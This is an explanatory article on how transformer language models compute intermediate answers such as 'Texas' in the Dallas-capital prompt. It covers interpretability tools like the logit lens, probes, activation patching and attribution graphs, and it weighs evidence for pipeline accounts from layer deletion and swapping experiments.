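# How transformer language models compute and represent intermediate answers

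## How a transformer computes, and how researchers read its internal states

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The architecture dates from 2017, and the GPT, Gemini and Claude models all build on it, as far as the companies have disclosed their designs. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, billions of them in a large model, until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. Nobody programs the steps that lead from a text to a prediction, so researchers have to look for them in the values the network computes along the way. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

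A good prediction often depends on something the text doesn't mention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas, which neither the prompt nor the reply names. If the model does the same, Texas is an intermediate answer, meaning a value or concept that a model computes on the way to its output and need not write down. The model could instead have memorised the whole sentence, without computing Texas.

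Pipeline models are one family of accounts of what happens between a language model's input and its output. In these accounts, the model recognises the input, retrieves an answer and filters it, in separate successive stages. Whether intermediate answers fit such stages depends on what researchers find inside the network and on what counts as finding it, which is not obvious.

### From a prompt to the next token

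The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it learned in training. The embedding does not depend on context, so "is" starts with the same numbers in every sentence.

After the embedding, each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms of this vector. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each of these components reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The residual stream at any point therefore equals the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added.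 The stream does no computing itself, and it is the only channel between components. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally that a component in layer 3, for example, can affect one in layer 20 only through this sum. No component can overwrite the stream, so to remove an earlier contribution, a component has to add its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

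The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. Consider a head at work on the last token, "is". It computes a query from the vector at "is" and a key from the vector at each position up to and including "is", multiplies the query with each key, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. A high weight on "Dallas" means that the head will mostly copy from there. What it copies is a separate matter. A second set of learned matrices selects part of the vector at "Dallas", often only 64 or 128 dimensions' worth, and determines in which directions of the stream at "is" the head will add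 it. Written out, the head's output at position *i* is

output(*i*) = Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*j*) · *W*, summed over all positions *j* ≤ *i*,

where *x*(*j*) is the residual stream at position *j*, *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight and *W* is the matrix that does the selecting and placing. The condition *j* ≤ *i* matters a good deal. A head can copy from earlier positions and never from later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the prediction of the next token comes from there.

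An MLP transforms the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions. It first multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one number for each of its neurons. There are typically several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The MLP then passes each number through a nonlinear function that suppresses weak ones, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the size of the stream. Many researchers think of this as a store of keys and values, an interpretation that *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes. Each neuron has a key, which is a pattern that it compares with the incoming vector, and a value, which is a vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to the match. For example, an MLP might receive a vector for Dallas and add one for Texas, though this is an idealisation because single neurons rarely correspond to such clear-cut concepts.

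After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by the output matrix (also called the unembedding), which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. "Austin" gets the highest probability. The run from embeddings to scores is one forward pass, and it predicts one token.

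### A residual stream with three numbers

Because components only ever add to the stream, and because the output matrix is linear, the score of a token splits exactly into contributions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as the contribution of the embedding, plus one term for each attention head, plus one for each MLP. (This ignores a rescaling of the vector before each component reads it, which complicates the bookkeeping without changing the idea.)

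In a toy example, the residual stream at "is" has three dimensions. The first number is positive for things related to Texas and negative for those related to California. The second is positive where the name of a state capital should come next. The third indicates that the prompt is in English. The vocabulary has three tokens, whose output columns are (1, 1, 0) for Austin, (1, −1, 0) for Houston and (−1, 1, 0) for Sacramento. The model computes a token's score by multiplying each number in the stream by the matching number in the token's column and adding the products.

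| Component | Vector it adds | Austin | Houston | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention head | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| MLP | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Sum | (2, 2, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The attention head adds information about Texas, which on its own leaves Austin tied with Houston, while the MLP raises the scores of capitals, which leaves Austin tied with Sacramento. Austin scores highest only when the two contributions are added, and softmax then gives it a probability of about 96 per cent. Neither component contains the answer, because "Austin" exists only once the output matrix has combined their contributions. A real model has hundreds or thousands of such terms, and many components also work indirectly, by writing something that a later component reads. The table leaves out these indirect effects.

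### Features, and why an answer has no obvious address

Unlike the three labelled numbers in the toy example, a single number in a real residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but entirely different numbers. On the prevailing view, meaning is carried by directions, each a particular mixture of many numbers. Researchers call a direction that stands for a concept or property a feature. The classic illustration comes from older word embeddings, where the vector for Madrid minus the vector for Spain, plus the vector for France, is close to the vector for Paris. In such a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many neurons and one neuron takes part in many patterns, which is why most neurons respond to many apparently unrelated inputs.

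A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, in which activating one feature also slightly activates others. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent. If a hundred other features are active at the same strength, their combined noise on any one feature is roughly a sixth of its strength, which a nonlinear function can mostly filter out. With thousands active, the noise would be too large to filter out. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a small share of the features is active on any given text.

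*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites a more generous estimate, that 100 dimensions can hold 100,000 directions all at 88 to 92 degrees to one another. That cannot be right, because the average squared cosine between so many directions must be at least about 1/100, which forces some pairs to be at least about 6 degrees away from perpendicular. It is still true that, for any fixed tolerance of overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

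*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks but left open how much carries over to real ones. Ferrando and colleagues report later evidence for it from the early layers of a language model, while Beckmann and Queloz call it a working hypothesis that may turn out to be false. Theoretical work has since turned to how accurately a feature's value can be recovered when features overlap. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a stored feature is useful only to the extent that something can read its value back, and the layer width this requires depends on what reads it.

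The phrase "the place where the answer is stored" is therefore unclear. The model's knowledge that Dallas is in Texas is in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The active representation of Texas exists only during a forward pass, as a direction that shares its neurons with many other features. Once a component adds it to the residual stream, it stays there through the later layers unless something cancels it. Attention heads may also copy it to other positions, so the same content can appear in dozens of places. A clear claim specifies a token position, a layer and a direction, and how changing that direction affects the output.

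The term "direction" is too narrow for some features. Beckmann and Queloz note that a model can also encode a change of meaning as movement through an angle. The months of the year, for example, fit on a circle, where December and January are neighbours, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. A feature of this kind is a curved shape in the space, so a tool that searches for single directions would pick up one coordinate of the circle and miss the rest.

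### Reading values out

The simplest way to read a middle layer is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It multiplies the residual stream at that layer by the output matrix, as if the layer were the last, to see which tokens score highest. This shows what the model would predict if it skipped all the remaining layers. In the toy example, the logit lens would show Austin and Houston tied after the attention head and before the MLP. The method needs very little compute and no training, and researchers can repeat it at each layer to see how a prediction develops.

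The logit lens will show a representation of Texas as the token "Texas" only if the representation points the same way as that token's column in the output matrix. A middle layer may well hold Texas in a form that later layers can use but the output matrix can't decode. Ferrando and colleagues report that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions in some models, and researchers have responded with learned corrections for each layer, such as the tuned lens. The newer Jacobian lens identifies the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, on average across many contexts. If a lens doesn't find a representation, that is weak evidence that the representation is absent.

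A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given value from internal activations without using the output matrix. To look for the state in Dallas-type prompts, researchers would collect activations from many prompts about cities, label each with the right state, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. A probe can find information in any direction, even if the information does not correspond to a token, but it finds only what researchers thought to label. A sufficiently powerful probe could also learn the table of cities and states itself. Given an activation that represents only "Dallas", it could then output "Texas" even though the model had not computed the state. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by checking how well the same probe learns random labels.

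### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe that passes every such check still shows only that an activation and a value are correlated. In the toy example, a probe on the third number would distinguish English prompts from French ones without error. But all three output columns have a zero in that place, so changing the third number to 0 or 50 doesn't change any score. The model doesn't use the prompt's language to choose between Austin, Houston and Sacramento, even though the language can be decoded from the stream.

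In real networks, an intermediate answer may be decodable from an activation even if the model doesn't use it. Training may leave by-products that correlate with what the model computes, and a representation that matters for one task may go unused in another. To test whether the model uses the answer, researchers have to intervene by changing that activation, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the output changes as expected. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar demand, in line with recent philosophical work which holds that an internal state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

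Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and held it at ten times its normal maximum. When a user asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature to produce its output. But the experiment shows only that later layers respond to the feature's direction when it is amplified far beyond its normal range. Researchers would get better evidence about a particular answer by removing or exchanging the representation at roughly its normal strength, and predicting beforehand which wrong answer the model will give.

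Activation patching does this by running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the Dallas prompt and the same sentence with Oakland. Researchers save an activation from the Oakland run, then rerun the Dallas prompt with the saved activation in place of the corresponding one. The remaining layers compute as usual, and the researchers compare the outputs. In the toy example, the attention head writes (−2, 0, 0) for Oakland. Patching that into the Dallas run changes the stream to (−2, 2, 1), so Austin's score drops to 0 and Sacramento's rises to 4. The patch changed the state but left the request for a capital in place, as one would expect if the head's output carried the state.

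Some researchers overwrite an activation with zeros, noise or an average over many prompts. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros and noise can put the network in conditions that never occur in normal operation, where a collapse of the output is weak evidence of what the activation normally does. A whole activation also carries many features at once, so a successful patch may have transferred more than the state being studied. For a more precise test, researchers can replace only the part of the activation that lies along one chosen direction. A patch that has no effect doesn't show that the component was unused, because later components may compensate for the damage, an effect called self-repair.

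Patchscopes use patching to decode hidden states. The researcher takes a hidden state from one run and inserts it at a placeholder position in a second prompt, which might request a description of whatever is at that position. The model then puts the state's content into words. This can yield a whole phrase, whereas the logit lens gives a ranking of single tokens, and the researcher can tailor the second prompt to the question being studied. But the model can also draw on its own knowledge in the second run. If the inserted state represents only Dallas, the layers above the insertion point may supply "Texas" themselves. A Patchscope alone is evidence that information is decodable, but it doesn't show whether the original run used that information, because it overwrites an activation only in the second run.

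### Attribution graphs

With the methods described so far, researchers must first guess which value to probe for or where to patch. They use attribution graphs to try to map which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt, without deciding in advance what to look for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build these graphs.

Superposition makes neurons poor units for such a map, so researchers first look for better ones. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Its training penalizes having many features active at once. Researchers still dispute whether these are the features the model itself uses. Ameisen and colleagues use a related network, the cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs.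 Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. People label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

Substituting these features for the MLPs produces a replacement model that imitates the original. For a given prompt, the researchers then fix the attention weights at their values from the original run and add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original. The direct influence of one feature on the next is then the first feature's activity multiplied by a connection weight. The complete graph of these influences can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold but loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

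The replacement model imitates the original only roughly. Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on half of the prompts, in a sample that excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. The error terms restore the match in output, but they appear in the graph as inputs with no explained source, and nobody can interpret them. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also shows what a head copied but not why it copied from that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to features on the tokens just after option B, but it doesn't show how the model singled out 1945.

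For these reasons they treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. Across many pairs of features, the influence assigned by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature, so a graph is a good guide to where to intervene, but the intervention is still needed. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. Others can now repeat the work on open models with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a freely available library that its developers tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

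### What depth allows

The order of the layers strictly limits what any of these tools could find, because within one forward pass a later layer can use an earlier layer's result but not the reverse. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the basic case, in which a head in the first layer writes something to the stream and a head in the second layer reads it. Such a pair can complete a repeated phrase, but only with the heads in that order. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later comes to "Aunt" again. The first-layer head has marked the position of "Sally" as one that follows "Aunt". The second-layer head, working at the new "Aunt", uses the mark to find "Sally" and copies it.

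For intermediate answers this has an odd consequence. Suppose that a model arrives at Texas only in layer 20, while the MLP that turns Texas into Austin sits in layer 12. Both pieces of knowledge are there, and the model can't combine them in that pass. Moving to another token position doesn't help, because a head in layer 12 reads the other positions as they stood after layer 11. Information can travel forward through the text and up through the layers, never down. A 32-layer model thus gets at most 32 rounds of attention and MLP in sequence, however long the prompt. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, review theoretical and experimental work on this and name depth as the main bottleneck for reasoning without written steps. Among the results they collect is a proof that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve problems in which the number of steps that must follow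 one another grows with the input, for example whether a path connects two points in a network. (The proof rests on standard assumptions of complexity theory.)

Writing a token gets around the limit. If the model writes "Texas", the next forward pass starts with the embedding of "Texas", which every layer can use, including the MLP in layer 12. This is one reason why a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer, can help with problems that are too deep for a single pass. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a written token carries about 15 bits, enough to pick one word from a vocabulary of about 33,000, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each carries 40,960. The second figure is the capacity of the format, and a model may use less of it. The attention heads in the new pass can also read what the model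 computed at all earlier positions, but each head can read only up to the layer below its own. A result that first appeared in layer 20 can therefore reach the lower layers only through the written token.

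## Pipeline models of answering and what they predict

Pipeline models explain answering as a series of stages carried out by successive layers. On the Dallas prompt, early layers would detect that the text is about Dallas and that the answer should be a capital. Middle layers would retrieve Texas and then Austin. Late layers would filter the candidates, suppressing others such as Houston so that "Austin" ranks highest.

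This version simplifies several more specific proposals. The teaching text *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) describes their shared idea that a transformer works through a series of stages, from basic features to abstract representations to a prediction. Their definitions of a stage differ, so a result that refutes one proposal may not refute another.

### Pipelines that engineers build

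The clearest pipelines are programs that people write around a language model. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) divides this process into preparing an index, computing how relevant each entry is to the query, retrieving the best entries and joining them to the query. An engineer can replace the search step without changing the rest and read the retrieved documents in a log.

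In most transformers, by contrast, all layers have the same design, and any specialization among them arose during training. The success of retrieval-augmented generation is therefore not evidence that a model retrieves facts from its own weights in a similar way.

### Stages by component, by task and by fact

*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of four stages: input processing (tokens and embeddings), understanding (attention heads), query (MLPs) and generation (the final conversion to probabilities). But every layer has both attention heads and an MLP, so a 32-layer model would go from understanding to query 32 times, which means the stages are types of component rather than successive parts of the network.

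Wang and colleagues assume this division without testing it. They use it to sort the internal signals from which they try to detect hallucinations, meaning plausible output that is false or conflicts with the input. A classifier that used the share of attention going to earlier tokens identified hallucinations by Llama-2-7B with 75 per cent accuracy on one dataset and 83 per cent on another. Signals from the logits gave only 51 to 63 per cent. This comparison is useful for building a detector, but the accuracies could be the same whether or not the model works in stages.

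In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied tasks in which the model has to find something in the prompt. Each prompt has a context, such as a story, and a request, such as a question about the city where the story takes place. They proposed that, at the last token position, middle layers process the request and late layers retrieve the answer from the context, and they tested this division.

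For the test, they ran a model on a story with a question asking for the city, saved the residual stream at the last position, and patched it into a run on another story with a different question. If the saved vector already held the answer, the patched model should output the first story's city, and if it held only the request, the second story's city. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, patching around layers 15 and 16 produced the second story's city as reliably as the model normally answers such questions. Patching before layer 13 had no effect, and patching after layer 27 produced the first story's city.

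The experiment covered 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and 15 tasks, including translation, factual recall and code. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the patched model kept at least 70 per cent of its normal probability for the right token. Patching also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector seems to represent the question's meaning rather than the prompt's layout. These results are good evidence that models of that period divide the work at the last position into ordered stages. They are weaker evidence about the network as a whole, because much of the work on the request probably happens earlier, at the question's tokens. Attention heads would then copy the result to the last position, which would explain why the effect appears so suddenly at layer 15.

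The hop-aligned view concerns chains of facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, attribute it to several earlier papers and define it in order to dispute it. Each hop has its own subset of layers, which computes

*e*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ), for *i* = 0, …, *k* − 1,

where *e*₀ is the entity in the question, *r*ᵢ is the relation at each step, *F*ᵢ is the lookup and *k* is the number of hops. For the Dallas prompt, *F*₀ takes Dallas and "state" and gives Texas, and *F*₁ takes Texas and "capital" and gives Austin. Since *F*₁ needs the output of *F*₀, Texas must appear in a lower layer than Austin, and in a four-hop question the entities must appear in the order of the hops. Liu and colleagues report that longer chains often break this order. They propose a looser account, in which MLPs in shallow layers recall many possibly relevant facts and attention heads in deeper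 layers extract the useful ones.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages for next-token prediction in general: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. The next section discusses them. Other researchers count three stages. Different measurements divide similar networks into two, three or four stages, which is a reason not to take any one set of boundaries too literally.

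### Why a pipeline is plausible

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the best argument, which is based on the order of the layers. To solve a problem by composition, a network has to break it into parts, solve them and combine the solutions. Each step needs the results of earlier ones, so later steps should happen in later layers, and problems with more steps should use more layers.

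A pipeline model correctly orders the steps that depend on one another, but it doesn't determine the order of other steps or the layer where each one happens. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model has to recognise "Dallas" before it can look up the state, but it can process the word "capital" at any point before it needs it. It might look up the state in layer 4 on one prompt and in layer 14 on another.

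The evidence on whether longer problems use more layers is mixed. Csordás and colleagues found no such effect in Llama 3.1 models for harder maths problems or for questions with more hops. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled task, in which the model reads a short family story and must name the relation between two people in a single token. The stories required two to ten steps. In some larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the accuracy of the logit lens began to rise several layers earlier for stories with few steps than for those with many. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also did badly on the task, so they may not have been composing the relations.

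Reuse is another reason to expect a pipeline. A network with a limited number of weights has to answer many kinds of question, and one shared retrieval routine needs fewer weights than a separate routine for each. Because every layer has its own weights, that routine sits at a particular depth, and any request that uses it must be in a form it can read by then. Reuse would therefore tend to make different tasks reach retrieval at similar depths. Variengien and Winsor's results fit this well. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the patch worked best somewhere between layers 39 and 43 on every task. In smaller models, simple pattern copying peaked earlier than the other tasks, so this shared timing isn't universal.

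### Five claims to test

Taken together, the proposals make five claims, though few of them commit to all five.

1. Stages occupy separate ranges of layers. The scheme of Wang and colleagues doesn't require this, but the others do. It would count against the claim if recognition, retrieval and filtering went on in the same layers, or if a single lookup were spread over most of the network. A little overlap would not, and Lad and colleagues explicitly allow for fuzzy boundaries. With unlimited overlap, however, the claim would no longer rule anything out.

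2. Stages run in a fixed order. If Austin regularly appeared in lower layers than Texas, or if researchers could reverse the order of two stages without harming the answer, the claim would be in trouble. Because a lens can miss an early representation of Texas, the order in which two entities become decodable is only indirect evidence. An early Austin might also come from a memorised link that bypasses Texas. In that case the pipeline might still exist, but the model did not need it for that prompt.

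3. Each stage has its own components, which researchers can remove or swap separately. The request patch supports this for whole blocks of layers, but Variengien and Winsor found no such modularity among single components. In Pythia-2.8b, the heads that fetched the answer varied with superficial details of the prompt. One head in layer 22 contributed substantially when the city was Cusco and hardly at all when it was another city. It would also count against the claim if removing a component damaged several stages at once. If removing it had no effect, self-repair might be the reason.

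4. Each stage passes on an explicit intermediate answer. This means that the next stage reads a representation of Texas, and not just a loose collection of associations with Dallas. Failure to decode Texas would be weak evidence against the claim. It would be much more damaging if researchers replaced Texas with California, at normal strength and wherever it occurs, and the model still answered "Austin" instead of "Sacramento". The request patch doesn't settle this, because what it transferred was a representation of the question.

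5. A last stage selects or blocks what earlier stages retrieved. For this, there must be several candidates before the selection. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a pattern of this kind in multiple-choice questions, where the permitted options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network and later layers settled on one. The claim would fail if the right answer had no competitors from the moment it appeared, or if selection were part of retrieval, as when an attention head copies only the requested item. It would also fail for refusals if the model blocked an answer before retrieving it.

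### Many contributions in parallel

The three-number example in the previous section had no pipeline, because neither the attention head nor the MLP used the other's output. Reversing their order would have given the same sum. A real model could answer in much the same way, with hundreds of components that each add a little evidence. Some would add evidence for places in Texas and others for capitals, and a few might store a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Lad and colleagues compare this to a vote, in which the loss of one voter rarely changes the result.

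Researchers first developed the closely related iterative inference hypothesis for residual networks, an older architecture whose layers also add to a running vector. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applies it to language models, treating each layer as a small update to a provisional prediction of the next token. With the tuned lens's learned corrections, these predictions tended to converge smoothly on the final output. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, also found that the loss of the provisional prediction fell along the residual stream, and that the speed of convergence reflected the model's uncertainty.

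Gupta and colleagues describe the process as guessing and then refining. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent in the final output. Later layers changed roughly 80 per cent of these early predictions. The guesses may come from the lens rather than the model, because training the lens to match the final output makes it favour common tokens when an activation contains little information about the next token. The result still shows that early layers contain too little information for a good prediction.

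Gradual refinement doesn't exclude a pipeline. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of transformers for tabular data, call iterative inference and the view that components have specialised roles "non-competing" hypotheses. A chain of specialised components could compute Texas while many others push the output towards Austin directly. A smooth curve from a lens isn't enough to distinguish the two, because the lens shows only support for the next token, and a layer could compute Texas without increasing support for "Austin". Averaging over many prompts would also smooth out stages that begin at slightly different depths in different prompts.

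Checking whether later components depend on earlier ones is more informative. If a component turns Texas into Austin, removing Texas changes what it writes, whereas in a vote the remaining components would write the same as before. Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on later layers. Layers in the second half had little influence on one another, although they mattered just as much for the prediction. When the researchers skipped second-half layers only at earlier tokens, predictions for later tokens barely changed, so those layers don't seem to compute results that the model reuses at later tokens. The main tests used only ten maths problems, but they suggest that a pipeline is more likely in the first half of the network, with mostly parallel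 refinement in the second.

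## Deleting and swapping layers

If a language model answers in stages, deleting a layer should leave a gap in the sequence, and swapping two layers should give one of them an input it can't use properly. Lad and colleagues tried both on 16 open models from five families, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 (both 2024). The models have 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers.

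To delete a layer, the researchers set its output to zero, so that the residual stream passed to the next layer unchanged. To swap two adjacent layers, they reversed their order, for example by running layer 8 before layer 7. They changed one layer or one pair at a time, without retraining. They then compared the next-token predictions with those of the intact model on text from the Pile, a large public collection. The main results come from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models.

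The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy, so the most likely next token usually stayed the same. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probability over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though not in GPT-2.

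An earlier deletion test in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to the actual next tokens. Top-1 accuracy can still drop noticeably, because a small disturbance can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Suppose that two neighbouring layers add *f* and *g* to the stream *h*. In the normal order, the result is

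*h* + *f*(*h*) + *g*(*h* + *f*(*h*)),

and after a swap it is

*h* + *g*(*h*) + *f*(*h* + *g*(*h*)).

The original and swapped orders give the same output if each layer writes the same vector whether or not the other has already run. Deleting the first layer leaves only *h* + *g*(*h*), the input plus what the second layer writes. Swaps did less harm than deletions, so middle layers apparently still write much of what they normally would when they run one place early or late. Lad and colleagues think this suggests that some of the operations can happen in either order, but they want more experiments before drawing a firm conclusion.

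This result is weak evidence against pipeline models in general, because swapping adjacent layers moves each one by only one place. If recognition took place in layers 1 to 5 and retrieval in layers 12 to 20, no such swap would make retrieval run before recognition. The result does count against a pipeline with a separate step in every layer, but most proposals don't require a division nearly that fine.

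### The four proposed stages

Because the damage was so uneven, Lad and colleagues looked for other differences between early, middle and late layers. They first measured how similarly each pair of layers arranges the same inputs relative to one another. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, neighbouring layers formed blocks with similar arrangements. From this and several other measurements, they proposed four stages.

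Detokenization joins tokens into words and names. Attention heads in early layers give much of their weight to nearby tokens, and this preference weakens with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. The head did not show this pattern when the last tokens of a sequence didn't form a word. The first layer also has attention heads, and in GPT-2 some of them favour pairs of tokens that belong together. So Lad and colleagues can't be strictly right to regard this layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token.

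In the feature engineering stage, the model builds up representations of meaning that depend on context. The researchers trained probes to detect whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At that peak, the logit lens still showed next-token probabilities spread over many candidates, so the model seems to have information about meaning before it turns this into a prediction. But the evidence for this stage is weak, because even the best probes were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and they don't show that the model uses what they detect.

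Prediction ensembling turns these features into support for particular tokens. To find the neurons responsible, Lad and colleagues multiplied each MLP neuron's output vector by the output matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and barely affects the rest. In all 16 models, these neurons first appear around the midpoint and then become more common. From about the same depth, the logit lens's predictions narrow and approach the final output.

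The last stage is residual sharpening, in which the model removes features that would add noise to the prediction. The evidence is a sharp rise in suppression neurons, which strongly lower the scores of a few tokens, and larger MLP outputs near the end of the network. Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers with each layer repeated once. Repeating layers from the second half made the final prediction more confident, and repeating those at 80 to 90 per cent of the depth improved results on some benchmarks. However, repeating a layer doubles the effect of both its prediction neurons and its suppression neurons, so the experiment doesn't separate sharpening from ensembling. The NeurIPS version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the stage "residual calibration" and changes its description of the whole scheme from a framework to a hypothesis.

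Lad and colleagues allow for fuzzy boundaries between stages, so several stages may occur within a single layer. Their curves are also averages, and individual tokens may take different paths. For example, the model might still need to join the pieces of a five-piece name in a layer where it is already working out the meaning of an ordinary word.

### How word pieces become a word

Detokenization has the best causal evidence of the four stages and is the closest to what pipeline models call input recognition. A tokenizer may store "table" as one token or split it into "ta" and "ble". If the word is split, the model has to combine the pieces before it can use what it has learned about tables. It has to do this at the last piece, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

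Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied how attention finds the other pieces. They analysed the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model without running it on any text. In GPT-2, the vector at each position starts as the sum of a token embedding *e* and a position embedding *p*. Apart from a rescaling, the score that determines how much a first-layer head at position *i* attends to position *j* is

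*s*(*i*, *j*) = (*e*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ) · *M* · (*e*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ) + *b* · (*e*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ),

where *M* and *b* are fixed by training. Multiplying this out gives six terms, and each can be studied separately. The term with *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ measures the affinity between two tokens wherever they stand in the text.

Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated this affinity for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" ranked first and "Al" second, which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top five included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They then tested how well high affinities identify token pairs that are common in web text. Head 7 scored 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while four of the 12 heads scored below 0.5. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. Together, these preferences direct attention to tokens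 that are close and likely to belong to the same word.

This explains where a head attends, but not how the model combines the information from those positions. The analysis covers one layer, and Kamoda and colleagues could not explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words. Their method also relies on features of GPT-2's design that many newer models lack.

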